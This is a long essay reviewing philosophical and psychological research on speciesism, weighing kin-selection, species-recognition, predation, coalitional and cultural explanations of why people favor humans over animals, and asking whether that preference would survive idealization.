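# Is favoritism toward humans an evolved coalitional bias or a cultural product, and would it survive idealization?

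## What favoritism toward humans is and what an account of its origin must explain

Most people put human beings before other animals. People eat animals, own them and run painful experiments on them, but would be horrified to see anyone do these things to a person. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) call this priority moral anthropocentrism in *Humans first*. Some people hold it because they think that animals feel less, or that a human life holds more that is worth losing. But many also seem to favor humans simply for being human, and researchers disagree about where that favoritism comes from. Possible sources include evolved biases toward relatives and allies, and the teaching and habits of particular cultures. The answer may affect how far anyone should trust the preference, and whether people would keep it if they knew more and had thought about it longer.

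### Speciesism as a description

Hopster (2022), in *Science and Speciesism*, traces the word "speciesism" to Richard Ryder, a clinical psychologist in Oxford who coined it in 1970. Peter Singer made it famous five years later in *Animal Liberation*, where he defined it as a prejudice in favor of the interests of one's own species. Calling something a prejudice condemns it, and some philosophers want speciesism to be unjustified by definition, just as murder is illegal by definition. But as Hopster argued earlier in *The Speciesism Debate* (2019), serious people disagree about whether speciesism is justified, and a definition cannot settle that disagreement. It is better to describe the attitude before judging it. In the descriptive sense, speciesism means giving more or less weight to similar interests because of the species of the individual who has them, which may or may not be a mistake.

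If a woman and a dog are both starving, and their hunger is equally intense and will last equally long, they have similar interests in ending it. Giving them different food is not evidence of speciesism, since they need different food. Singer's principle requires equal consideration of similar interests, which is compatible with very different treatment. Someone is speciesist if they agree that the two suffer alike but still count the woman's suffering for more because she is human. If they give the dog's hunger a tenth of the weight they give hers, that fraction measures how much they discount the dog's suffering because of its species.

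Whether a preference for humans is speciesist depends on whether the interests being compared are similar. Hopster compares a human parent, who suffers immensely from the death of a child, with a green sea turtle, which does not care for its young and is unlikely to feel anything as sophisticated as regret. A person who gives weight to the parent's grief and none to the turtle's is not discounting the turtle, because the turtle has no such grief. Singer himself allows that death can be a greater loss to a being with a sense of its own existence over time. So for many everyday choices in favor of humans, it remains open whether speciesism played any part.

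Most adults in experiments favor a human over an animal even when the researchers match their mental capacities. This counts against the most popular alternative explanation, which is that people value humans for abilities such as talking, planning years ahead and judging right from wrong. Anyone who consistently reasoned this way would give the same standing to an ape or an alien with the same abilities. Caviola and colleagues also found that people give some weight to capacities, so an explanation of speciesism covers only part of moral anthropocentrism.

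On a subtler version of the capacity explanation, people use species as a quick sign of intelligence, much as an airline uses a pilot's age as a rough guide to eyesight. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, argues against this with a thought experiment about glasses through which every rational, self-aware creature glows. If species were only a stand-in for such abilities, people would buy the glasses, stop relying on species, and treat humans who don't glow the way they now treat pigs. Jaquet finds this incredible, and suspects that people mostly cite human intelligence to justify their favoritism after the fact. Jaquet is only predicting how people would behave in an imaginary case, but the prediction fits what the experiments have found.

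Schenk, Agranov and colleagues (2026) also complain, in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, that psychologists apply the word "speciesism" to several different things, including ranking humans over animals, ranking pets over other animals, and supporting practices such as animal testing. These don't always go together. Many people care about animals and still eat them, and someone could rank humans far above animals while opposing factory farms. The dispute over origins is mainly about how people weigh a human's interests against an animal's, though the special place of pets will also be relevant.

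### Four questions about origin

"Where does the preference come from?" combines several questions, which the ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated in 1963. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) illustrates them with fever. A full explanation of fever covers the mechanism that detects an infection and raises body temperature, how this mechanism develops in an individual, its evolutionary history, and the advantage it gave to the animals that had it.

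Tinbergen's four questions can also be asked about favoritism toward humans. The first is what happens in an adult's mind when she saves the person and leaves the dog. She may feel kinship with the person, apply a rule, or register who is on her side. The second is how a child develops the preference and what experiences that requires. The third is how old the preference is. For Tinbergen, this question concerned a trait's descent through ancestral species, but for a human attitude it must also cover the history of ideas and customs, since teachers can pass a ranking to pupils without any genetic change. The fourth is whether natural selection shaped the preference, that is, whether people who had it left more descendants because they had it.

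An answer to one of these questions rarely settles another. *Darwin in Mind*, a critique of evolutionary psychology, argues that an account of how a brain evolved supplies hypotheses about how it works, which researchers then have to test. *Through Time and Across Traits*, on human evolution, adds that many disputes disappear once the two sides see that they are answering different questions about the same trait. Some of the dispute over speciesism is like this, since it could be true both that children pick it up from adults and that selection favored it. Other parts of the dispute are real disagreements. If nobody ranked humans above animals until a particular practice or doctrine appeared, then selection did not build that ranking into the species long before.

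### Adaptation, by-product and learned trait

Selection can produce a trait in more than one way. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) sorts the products of evolution into adaptations, by-products and random noise. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped those who had it. A by-product is a trait that selection did not favor for itself but that accompanies one it did. *Misconception Monday*, from the American science-education group NCSE, uses blood as an example. Hemoglobin is an adaptation for carrying oxygen, while the redness of blood is a by-product that has no function and exists only because hemoglobin is red.

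*Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) mentions that putting one's own species first may have been adaptive because it promoted kinship bonds, group cohesion and cooperation. But those are benefits of favoring relatives, companions and partners. To show that the preference for humans as such is an adaptation, one would need evidence that choosing humans over animals increased reproductive success beyond what came from choosing one's own people over everyone else. If it did not, the preference could still be a by-product of narrower loyalties, as the redness of blood is a by-product of hemoglobin.

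A learned trait is one that a person acquires through experience, whether by instruction, imitation or living among certain practices. This category overlaps with the other two. People use evolved capacities to learn French, although selection did not produce French itself. A child might likewise learn to rank humans above pigs through an evolved readiness to copy adults or to sort individuals into "us" and "them", with the ranking itself coming entirely from what the child sees and hears at family meals.

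Three bad inferences turn up again and again in arguments about origins.

- **From "learned" to "recent".** The great chain of being, a ladder that runs from minerals through plants, animals and humans up to God, is a doctrine, and people had to learn it. As Hopster's history of the debate recounts, it has its roots in Aristotle, which makes it more than two thousand years old.
- **From "universal" to "innate".** Practically every adult believes that water is wet, because everyone has met water. In the same way, if every society uses animals for food or labor, every child meets that practice, and might draw the same lesson from it without any inborn push.
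- **From "evolved" to "fixed".** An Egyptian vulture that has never seen an ostrich egg will break one open with a stone. If the eggs keep turning out to be empty, it eventually stops.

Ordinary people use the word "innate" for traits that resist environmental influence, traits typical of a species and traits that serve a purpose, and they shift between these meanings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). Philosophers tested this with descriptions of birdsong that varied each feature separately. Evidence of any one feature made people more likely to call the song innate, and scientists did no better than laypeople. People were more consistent when the researchers showed them how the cases differed and asked for reasons. It is therefore safer to ask separately whether speciesism is typical of humans, how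 flexible it is and whether it was selected for.

### Three positions, and why origin might matter

The coalitional view holds that favoritism toward humans comes from evolved mental processes that track who is allied with whom and lead people to favor their own side, which in this case is humanity. The cultural-construction view holds that particular practices and doctrines produced the ranking of humans above animals, and that each generation learns this ranking from the last. On a third view, people have an evolved disposition to favor some individuals over others, and culture determines which individuals they favor.

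The choice between these explanations has practical importance when we ask which of people's values would survive idealization. To idealize someone's values is to ask what they would value if they were better informed, more consistent and had reflected for longer. Hopster draws a related contrast between the "first-off" intuitions that a survey collects and the "tutored" ones that might emerge from a Socratic dialogue. Some proposals give idealized values a great deal of authority. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, for example, a very advanced AI would do what humans would agree in wanting after idealization. Knowing where a value comes from may help predict whether it would survive. If people discount pigs because they are wrong about what pigs can feel, the discount should shrink when they learn the truth. An attachment to one's own side can persist without any factual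 error, so information alone may not remove it, although a person could still come to disown it.

### What needs explaining

The preference for humans is strong. A large international study of dilemmas about self-driving cars, cited in *Children Prioritize Humans over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021), found that sparing humans over animals was one of the two strongest preferences worldwide, along with saving the greater number. In the 2021 paper's own experiments, most adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs. If those adults were adding up the value of lives, they valued a dog's life at less than a hundredth of a human's.

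That fraction probably overstates the species discount, because people may think a human loses far more by dying than a dog does, in which case the interests are not similar. Spanish adults in the 2025 study split almost evenly when asked to choose between one person and five equally intelligent monkeys. The two results do not strictly conflict, since the animals, samples and numbers all differ. Still, people might not apply an enormous discount for species alone, and a theory that predicted one would then be wrong.

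The method also has problems. Schenk and colleagues point out that someone who must save either the human or the animal favors one species whichever they choose, and that a person might save a pig because pigs are useful. The 2025 experiments let people answer that they could not decide, which addresses the first worry but not the second.

The preference also extends to strangers. Adults save the humans in these dilemmas even though those humans are unnamed and have no connection to them. A bias toward relatives or allies does not obviously explain this, since a stranger on another continent is neither in any ordinary sense. It is less certain how far the preference extends. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research with students from 41 cultural groups. The groups agreed in ranking family highest and murderers lowest in the moral hierarchy, but only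 21 placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. Reefs and forests are not individual animals, so this does not show that anyone would rescue a dog before a foreigner. It does suggest that being human is not always enough to put a stranger ahead of everything else in nature.

An account of favoritism toward humans must also explain why people make an exception for pets. Pigs and dogs are roughly comparable in intelligence, as the Association for Psychological Science notes, yet many people in Western societies eat pigs and live with dogs. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, propose that people make two kinds of judgment. They especially like dogs, but when they deliberate they give dogs about the same moral status as pigs, elephants and chimpanzees, and rank all of them below humans. On this reading, affection for dogs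 does little to raise their moral status. The exception can hardly be a specific adaptation for every kind of pet, since Fleischman, in *Animal Ethics and Evolutionary Psychology*, counts keeping cats as companions among the fairly recent ways people have dealt with animals, and hunting among the much older ones. Either the exception is a matter of custom, or pets trigger feelings that evolved for something else.

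Finally, the preference grows with age, and children in the United States, Spain and Poland favor humans less than adults do. Wilks and colleagues took their results as a hint that culture conditions people to see humans as superior. That is reasonable, but a trait can also appear late without being taught, as puberty does. All three countries are Western, so nobody yet knows whether children elsewhere follow the same path. An evolutionary account has to explain why the preference is weaker in children, while a cultural account has to identify which lessons produce the preference and why children who already eat meat and visit zoos have not yet absorbed them.

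## Explanations from kin selection, species recognition and predation

Most evolutionary explanations of kindness start with the family. A parent who feeds her children leaves more descendants than one who lets them starve, and the same reasoning extends, with less force, to nephews and cousins. Mathematically, it does not extend to all of humanity, at least not directly, so kin selection does not directly explain the preference for humans over animals as a very weak form of family feeling.

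### Hamilton's rule

Biologists use "altruism" more narrowly than other people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, they judge an act by its effect on reproductive fitness (roughly, the number of offspring), whatever the intentions behind it. Vampire bats regularly regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed that night, and this can be altruistic even if the bats intend nothing.

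It is puzzling that selection could favor a gene that makes its carriers give things away. The biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964 that such a gene can spread if the help goes to others who are likely to carry copies of it. Selection favors helping when

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both in expected offspring, and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, so if helping means having one fewer child, the gene spreads only if a sibling gains more than two children or a cousin more than eight. Birch and Okasha (2015) repeat a story that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the gene would exactly break even.

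For a random member of the population, r is zero, even though any two people share nearly all of their DNA. This is because r measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the gene for helping than an average member of the population, not overall similarity. If a fraction p of the population has the gene, and the recipient has it with probability q, then r = (q − p)/(1 − p). For someone picked at random, q equals p, so the numerator is zero.

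Suppose that 90 percent of people carry the gene and that a child carries it exactly when its parent does. A carrier gives up one child so that a random stranger can have three more. On average, 2.7 of the stranger's extra children carry the gene, but the child she gave up would certainly have carried it. Her act therefore adds two children to the population, of whom an average of 1.7, or 85 percent, are carriers. This is below the original 90 percent, so the gene becomes slightly rarer. If she had instead helped her sister, who has a 95 percent chance of carrying the gene, 92.5 percent of the added children would have been carriers, and the gene would have become more common.

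| Recipient | r | Benefit needed to outweigh a cost of one child | Carriers among the children added in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | More than 2 children | 92.5% |
| First cousin | 1/8 | More than 8 children | 86.9% |
| Random member of the population | 0 | No benefit is enough | 85% |

In most rescue dilemmas the rescuer runs no risk, so the cost, c, is close to zero and the rescuer only decides who benefits. Relatedness, r, is zero for an unrelated human, and saving a dog does not spread the rescuer's genes either. Saving the human is therefore consistent with kin selection, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

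### The good of the species

Another idea is that people favor humans because this helps the species to survive, since a species whose members look after one another might well outlast one whose members do not. But selection also works within a species, and much faster. If everyone in a population helps everyone else, a mutant who accepts help and gives none saves the time and resources that others put into helping, has more children on average, and passes this trait on to them. Over many generations helpers become rare, even if the whole species is worse off. Species die out too seldom for their extinctions to reverse this.

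Members of the same species are also each other's closest competitors. Early humans competed with strangers from the next valley for game, water and perhaps mates, but not with hares. If anything, one might expect selection to make people warier of unfamiliar humans than of most animals.

Richard Dawkins made this case to a wide audience in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). ProSocial World's *Why is everyone still so muddled about selfish genes* quotes his view that universal love and the welfare of the species are concepts that "simply do not make evolutionary sense." In the same chapter, Dawkins discussed speciesism by name. He observed that a human fetus has far more legal protection than an adult chimpanzee. He wrote that he did not know whether speciesism had a sounder logical footing than racism, but he did know that it had no proper basis in evolutionary biology.

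With that last remark, Dawkins was denying that the species is biologically the natural unit of altruism. He did not doubt that people have the preference. In *Gaps in the Mind* (1993), he invented a letter from a well-meaning person who objects to saving gorillas while any human child in Africa still suffers. He criticized the double standard behind it as automatic and unthinking, though he allowed that there might be a good case for putting the children first. A habit of mind can be widespread and have an evolutionary cause even if selection never favored it for the sake of the species.

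Some biologists think that selection between groups also matters, and Birch and Okasha describe the relationship between that theory and kin selection as often strained. But the competing groups usually belong to the same species, so this kind of selection would favor loyalty to one's own group against other humans, which is a coalitional bias.

### Misfiring signs of kinship

People cannot inspect each other's genes, so they judge who is kin by signs such as who grew up in the same household, who is always around and who looks like them. Such signs can mislead, as when a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick that gapes in its nest. The best way to repair the kinship explanation is to suppose that humans make a comparable mistake about each other, and that favoritism toward humans is a by-product of favoritism toward family. If our ancestors lived in small groups and met few strangers, a rough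 tendency to be kind to anyone with a human face and voice would mostly have benefited relatives. In a modern city, the same tendency would extend to millions of unrelated people.

This is plausible, though incomplete. In other species, too, helping often isn't limited to kin. *Gene-juggling* (1979), the British philosopher Mary Midgley's attack on *The Selfish Gene*, points out that advanced social animals show much casual friendliness, often from the strong to the weak, even between unrelated animals. On her account, their societies are held together by emotions, which don't closely follow genealogy.

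The difficulty is that people discriminate so sharply among humans. If the signs of kinship are crude enough to include everyone with a human face, people should treat a brother and a foreigner fairly evenly, but they don't. If the signs are fine enough to tell the two apart, the foreigner shows few of them and should get little benefit. A defender can combine the two by proposing a low baseline of concern for any human and extra concern for those who seem close, but then the baseline needs testing.

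In *Choosing between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal*, Topolski, Weaver and colleagues (2013) asked 573 people to imagine that a bus was about to hit a pet and a person, and that they could save only one. The person was, in turn, a foreign tourist, a stranger from the participant's hometown, a distant cousin, a best friend, a grandparent and a sibling. Participants went through the list twice, once with their own pet in danger and once with somebody else's. When the pet was their own, 40.2 percent chose to save it over the tourist and 2 percent chose to save it over a sibling.

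Family feeling matters here, but it depends more on emotional closeness than on genetic relatedness. Participants were more willing to sacrifice a distant cousin to save their pet than to sacrifice a best friend, who normally shares no recent ancestor with them. If family feeling misfires, it seems to misfire onto the dog at home more readily than onto the tourist, and many people say the dog is family. The misfire hypothesis predicts such errors, but it can explain favoritism toward humans only if the errors favor humans.

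When the pet belonged to somebody else, only 12.6 percent of people saved it. Neither the pet nor the human was familiar in this case, so there does seem to be a high baseline preference for humans. But it doesn't look much like a weaker form of family feeling. Among the people who explained why they had saved the tourist over their own pet, 91.9 percent wrote that human life is more valuable than animal life. Those who had saved the pet mostly wrote about love. People are often poor judges of their own motives, so these answers aren't decisive, but they seem to reflect a belief that humans rank above animals more than affection for a stranger.

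Topolski and colleagues recruited some participants through a website for pet owners, which probably raised the number who chose the pet. They also presented the people in the same order every time, from the tourist to the sibling, which may have encouraged participants to change their answers steadily along that order.

If people favor humans because humans look like relatives, they should favor humans less strongly over chimpanzees than over dogs. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) gave 412 Polish children and adults dilemmas about preventing harm and handing out snacks, and both age groups favored humans more strongly over chimpanzees than over dogs. Familiarity quite likely outweighed resemblance, since Poles know dogs and have hardly ever met a chimpanzee. But if familiarity is so powerful, it is odd that people favor an unknown foreigner so strongly over an unknown dog.

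### Midgley's species bond

The repair is left with a sign that shows only whether someone is human, with no degrees. This would be a sign of species, and other animals have something similar. Durham University's *As mass extinctions loom these philosophers could help us rediscover our place* describes species-imprinting, the process by which a lion cub comes to identify with lions and a cygnet with swans. Human infants also attend to people from early on. Perhaps the preference for humans came with the ability to recognize them and has nothing to do with kinship.

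Midgley defended a view of this sort in *Animals and Why They Matter* (1983). She thought preferring one's own species was natural in a way that racial prejudice was not, and she disliked the word "speciesism" because it suggested that the two were alike. She argued that you learn nothing about how to treat a person from their race, whereas a zookeeper must know an animal's species even to prepare a cage for it. McElwain (2016) explains in *The Mixed Community* that Midgley held that the barrier between species is real and that the bonds within a species matter to social creatures like us, so an ethics that ignored them would treat people as disembodied intellects.

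Midgley's zookeeper example supports a weaker conclusion than she wanted. It shows that species matters for knowing what an animal needs, which Singer already allows, but not that human interests should count for more than the similar interests of other animals.

Her claim about bonds is more relevant to origins, but recognizing one's own species is not the same as favoring it. A male robin can tell robins from wrens, and he uses this ability to drive other robins out of his territory. To explain favoritism, we must also assume that humans are disposed to treat well anyone they recognize as human. But they are plainly disposed to treat only some fellow humans well, so the problem of discrimination among humans comes back.

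Midgley also compared the barrier to a tall wire fence that stops a formally dressed adult but has gaps lower down, through which children and young animals pass all the time. All human communities have included animals, and taming them worked because both people and the animals were social and could form individual attachments. A small child may rank the family dog above her cousins, and Midgley held that children have to learn from others that their obligations stop at human beings. She called nearness "a perfectly real and important factor in our psychology", but denied that it should always take priority.

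So the bond that Midgley considered natural is moderate. It could explain why a person tends to choose human company, and why she saves the human when all else is equal. It is much less obvious that it could explain why nearly all adults in Wilks and colleagues' experiments saved one human over a hundred dogs or a hundred pigs. By Midgley's own account, some of the exclusiveness has to come from teaching.

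### Petrinovich's dilemmas

The psychologist Lewis Petrinovich attributed more to evolution, and was among the first to look for evidence in moral dilemmas. In *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993) gave university students a questionnaire with two dilemmas, and varied who would live and who would die. The differences that most influenced the answers were species, whether someone held an abhorrent political philosophy (the example was Nazism), and inclusive fitness, meaning the kind of ties that Hamilton's rule would favor. Next came what they called the social contract, and the number of individuals at stake. It mattered only a little whether the student had to act or merely let things happen, whether a person belonged to an elite, or whether an animal belonged to an endangered species.

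*A preliminary cross-cultural study of moral intuitions* (O'Neill and Petrinovich, 1998) compared American and Taiwanese answers to 25 variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill whoever is on the track unless someone diverts it toward someone else. The Taiwanese students answered much as several American samples had, and the same considerations mattered to them. O'Neill and Petrinovich took this as support for an evolved human nature, with tendencies that would once have increased inclusive fitness and made reciprocal altruism (helping those likely to help in return) more likely.

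The findings support that conclusion only weakly, since students in both countries grew up where people eat animals and the law protects humans. Two societies are too few to tell whether the findings reflect a similar upbringing or a shared evolutionary past, and university students probably differ less between societies than most other people do.

The students' reaction to Nazis is a problem for any theory that people favor humans simply for being human, because Nazis have human faces and belong to the species as fully as anyone else. If political allegiance can matter nearly as much as species, people are responding to something besides kinship or species membership.

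Reciprocity explains this result better, since a Nazi may be a bad person to rely on. It also explains why people favor humans over most animals, because a stranger might one day return a favor and a pig will not. But the strangers in a dilemma will never repay anyone, so this explanation, too, requires an evolved tendency to misfire. It also doesn't separate humans from animals that do repay people, such as guard dogs.

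Answers to such dilemmas also depend on wording. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, described the same outcomes to some participants in terms of killing and to others in terms of saving, and the choice of word strongly influenced the answers. This is a reason not to treat any single percentage as a measure of an inherited disposition, although wording need not change the order in which people rank humans and animals.

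Petrinovich later built a moral argument on this foundation in *Darwinian Dominion* (1999). He accepts that other animals can think, suffer and have needs, but argues that human interests should take priority over comparable interests of other species because humans have a unique set of cognitive abilities, which develop out of emotional attachments. This position is speciesism in the descriptive sense, and he defends it openly. He uses the argument to discuss animal research, meat, zoos and pets.

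Petrinovich's reason combines abilities and attachments, which cover different individuals. An argument based on abilities leaves out newborns and people with severe cognitive disabilities. Parents' love for their newborns would bring them under an argument based on attachments, but that argument covers only those to whom somebody is attached. In the bus dilemma, two people in five put a pet ahead of a tourist. Petrinovich would need an attachment to humans in general, which neither kin selection nor reciprocity readily produces. Whether an evolved attachment justifies anything is a separate ethical question.

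### The predation hypothesis

All of these are attempts to explain why people care about humans they don't know. Another possibility is that people care only a little about strangers, and selection removed nearly all of their concern for animals. Even slight concern for a stranger would then be enough to make people choose the stranger over a pig. The main attraction of this hypothesis is that it avoids the problem of relatedness.

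The writer Magnus Vinding argues in *We Should Expect to Be Extremely Biased About Speciesism* that our ancestors' survival depended on killing and eating animals, so anyone who took animals seriously in moral terms would have been much less likely to survive and reproduce. If the attitude had spread, it might have endangered the whole tribe. Vinding suggests that this helps explain why many people seem to feel threatened when they meet someone who holds it today. Vinding also thinks that a culture which sells animals' body parts in every supermarket adds a great deal of bias.

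Concern for animals need not have stopped people from killing them, though the argument depends on the assumption that it would have. A hunter can feel for a deer and still shoot it, particularly if his children are hungry. People had to be willing to kill prey when it mattered, and the most efficient way for selection to produce that willingness may have been to let hunger or habit override sympathy for a while. General indifference would also have had disadvantages. Midgley argued that "exploitation requires sympathy", since people who hunt, herd or train animals have to read their moods. A skilled hunter might understand an animal without caring about it, but if the two abilities share any mechanisms, selection could not easily have removed one and kept the other.

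Meat-eaters' psychology also counts against the hypothesis. People tend to deny that animals can suffer, and they do so more for animals they class as food than for pets, as Caviola and colleagues note in reviewing this research. Psychologists interpret this as a way of easing the discomfort of eating some animals while loving others. The denial also increases when people expect to eat the animal soon, which Vinding rightly cites as a sign of bias. But if evolution had made people indifferent to animals, they would have no discomfort to ease.

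If selection had blunted concern for prey, we would expect some sign of this in young children, especially in how they value pigs. Wilks and colleagues found that children aged five to nine did value pigs less than dogs, but most chose to save ten pigs over one human. This does not refute the hypothesis, because the indifference could emerge later, around the age when young people in foraging societies begin to hunt in earnest. But its defenders then have to explain why the indifference emerges so late, and why it does so in people who have never hunted.

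Selection through hunting should have lowered concern most for the kinds of animals that people regularly ate. If adults discount rarely hunted animals just as heavily, some other cause is involved. The Polish results fit the hunting explanation poorly, because chimpanzees were not a staple food anywhere near Poland and still fared worse than dogs. Dogs may be a special case, though, because they have lived with people for thousands of years.

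A better test would be to study people who still live by hunting. The hypothesis implies that, among hunters of similar skill, those who care more about animals bring home less meat and raise fewer children. If they do as well as the others, concern for animals was probably never as deadly as Vinding describes.

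## The view that favoritism toward humans is coalitional bias

Kin selection and species recognition both have trouble explaining why people discriminate sharply among humans yet usually put even a human stranger ahead of an animal. The coalitional view holds that people have evolved ways of working out who is on their side, and that they favor those individuals over everyone else. On this view, a stranger counts as one of "us" when the choice is between the stranger and a pig.

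### What coalitional psychology is for

In *Groups in Mind* (2010), the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides define a coalition as a group of individuals who coordinate their actions to reach a common goal and share the benefits. Three hunters who drive a deer into an ambush and divide the meat form a coalition, and so do two friends who back each other in quarrels. Coalitions are hard to keep together because their members have to settle on the same plan at the same time and deal with free riders, who take a share of the benefits without doing their part. Tooby and Cosmides argue that natural selection gave people specialized abilities for both tasks, including a readiness to punish free riders.

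People also need to know about coalitions they don't belong to. Someone who fights a neighbor over a carcass may also face the neighbor's brothers and friends, so it helps to know in advance who will support whom. Tooby and Cosmides think such conflicts were common and dangerous enough to shape the human mind, and they cite reports that in some small-scale societies a third of the men die violently. Those societies may not be typical of prehistory, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because alliances also affected who got their way within a community in peacetime.

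Tooby and Cosmides trace much of morality to the same source. A person who does what many others dislike risks uniting them against him, so he benefits from adopting their values and winning allies for his own. Power matters in this bargaining. A parent can tell a child that it is wrong to throw balls in the living room, but the child is too weak to impose rules on the parent. A pig can't punish people or recruit supporters, so nobody has to bargain with it. If moral rules came out of such bargaining, we would expect them to favor humans, including infants, who usually have parents to bargain for them.

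### How people sort others into groups

Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism* (2021), follows the philosopher Édouard Machery in describing the process in three steps. People notice which groups matter in their surroundings. They use markers such as skin color, language and clothing to tell who belongs to which group. They then form different attitudes to insiders and outsiders. They generalize about outsiders, deny them some human qualities, give their interests less weight and come to believe that this is right. Jaquet calls this tendency tribalism. The moral belief is important for explaining speciesism because many people think that humans matter more, in addition to feeling more warmly toward them.

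People need markers because alliances are usually invisible. A fight or a crisis reveals who is loyal to whom, but such moments are rare. Anyone who noticed that allies tended to share a trait that was always observable, like an accent or a style of dress, could use it to predict who would take which side. Almost any trait could serve as a marker if it correlated with the alliances.

People need very little reason to favor their own group. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the classic experiments that the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published in 1971. The researchers told 14- and 15-year-olds that they had been grouped by their guesses at the number of dots on a screen, or by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. But the grouping was random, and none of the teenagers knew who else was in their group. The teenagers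 then chose how to divide money between anonymous members of the two groups. They consistently favored their own group, even when another option would have paid the two groups more in total.

Billig and Tajfel got a similar result in 1973 after telling participants that the groups were random. Jaquet emphasizes that people in this research care more about how far ahead their group is than about how much it gets. They will accept less money for their own group if this leaves the other group further behind.

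The strength of the effect varies. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarize a review of four decades of research, which found that favoritism increased when people thought they had chosen their group or shared a common fate with it, and decreased when researchers emphasized equality. A 2025 study found favoritism in all 20 countries it covered, though more in some than in others.

These results help the coalitional view by showing that favoritism doesn't require a history of conflict, which humans don't have with pigs. But the teenagers were only allocating small sums of money between strangers. Nobody has found that admirers of Klee would let a hundred admirers of Kandinsky die to save one of their own, whereas most adults would save one human rather than a hundred dogs. If both preferences come from the same tendency, something must make it far stronger when the groups are different species.

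### Sorting by race and by team

*Can race be erased?* (Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides, 2001) proposes that people notice race as a by-product of tracking alliances. Earlier research suggested that people automatically register the race, sex and age of everyone they meet. Selection could well have favored noticing sex and age. But our ancestors traveled on foot and rarely moved more than 40 miles, so they would almost never have met anyone we would now assign to another race. In a segregated society, skin color helps to predict who sides with whom, and people notice it as they would a uniform.

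To test this, they showed students photographs of eight young men from two basketball teams that had been in a fight the season before. Each team had two Black and two white players, so race didn't indicate which team a man was on. The students saw 24 angry sentences, each shown for 8.5 seconds next to a photograph of the speaker. The students then took a surprise test in which they had to match each sentence to the man who had said it.

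The test was difficult, and the researchers studied the mistakes. A student who has mentally sorted the men by race will tend to confuse two Black players or two white players, while one who has sorted them by team will tend to confuse teammates. The researchers corrected for the number of wrong answers of each kind available, then expressed the strength of each tendency as an effect size, which was near 0 if students didn't sort the men that way and closer to 1 the more strongly they did.

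When all the players wore the same color and only their words revealed their teams, students sorted them more by race (0.67) than by team (0.31). When each team had its own color, sorting by team rose to 0.79 and sorting by race fell to 0.49. In a repeat with new faces, sorting by race fell from 0.57 to 0.15, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Less than four minutes of seeing the teams was enough to remove much of the influence of a lifetime of experience with race. Other students, who saw teams of men and women, continued to sort the players strongly by sex.

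Later work supports the hypothesis better than it supports this experiment's results. In *Can race really be erased?* (2014), Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel repeated the comparison online with 463 people. Team colors again made people sort less by race, but the drop was only 0.09, compared with 0.18 and 0.28 on the same scale for the two original drops.

Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, then pointed out a flaw in the original experiment that readers had missed despite more than a thousand citations. The experiment's two versions differed only in the jerseys. In both, the teams were racially mixed, and students could work out from the conversation who was on which team. The experiment couldn't show what happens when people learn that race no longer predicts alliances, because it had no version without alliances to compare with.

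Pietraszewski made the missing comparison in a study of 396 students. Some saw the same faces, shirt colors and equally hostile remarks, but nothing suggested that there were teams. These students ignored the shirts and sorted people strongly by race and sex. Students who knew about the teams sorted much less by race, and only somewhat less by sex, if at all.

| Experiment | What students saw | Sorting by race | Sorting by sex |
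|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzban and colleagues | Teams, same jersey color | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Kurzban and colleagues | Teams, different jersey colors | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Pietraszewski | No teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Pietraszewski | Soccer teams | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Pietraszewski | Basketball teams | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Pietraszewski | Basketball teams, jersey colors still visible in the memory test | −0.07 | 0.62 |

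The last row probably exaggerates the effect, because students could partly match hostile sentences to shirts without remembering the speaker. Pietraszewski thinks the true effect is between that row and the two above it.

Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, found that cooperation could also reduce sorting by race, sometimes to nothing, even when the groups were not enemies. In one set of these experiments, everyone wore a gray shirt, so that only people's behavior revealed which charity group they belonged to. Sorting by sex did not change.

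The experiments used photographs only of humans, and they measured how people sort others, not how much they value them. The evolutionary argument about race also doesn't transfer neatly to species. Kurzban and colleagues inferred that race must stand in for something else because our ancestors hardly ever met people of other races. But our ancestors met animals every day and had good reason to distinguish them from people. People probably register species much as they register sex, regardless of alliances. If so, coalitional psychology isn't needed to explain why people notice the boundary between humans and animals, though it may still explain why they favor humans.

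### Jaquet's case that humanity is the in-group

Jaquet argues that speciesism is largely a product of tribalism. Tribalism has more effect when the boundary between groups is more salient, and Jaquet thinks no boundary could be more salient than the one between humans and animals. If that is right, it would explain why people favor humans much more strongly than they favor fellow admirers of the painter Klee.

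Jaquet cites research on children to show that people see humans and animals as two groups. In many cultures, young children believe that humans are not animals, and it takes a good deal of schooling to persuade them otherwise. Infants also seem to recognize animals as a general category before they distinguish one species from another. Jaquet concludes that the division is universal and innate. But treating humans and animals as different kinds of thing is not the same as ranking them, just as children learn early that spoons are not animals without seeing the two as rival groups.

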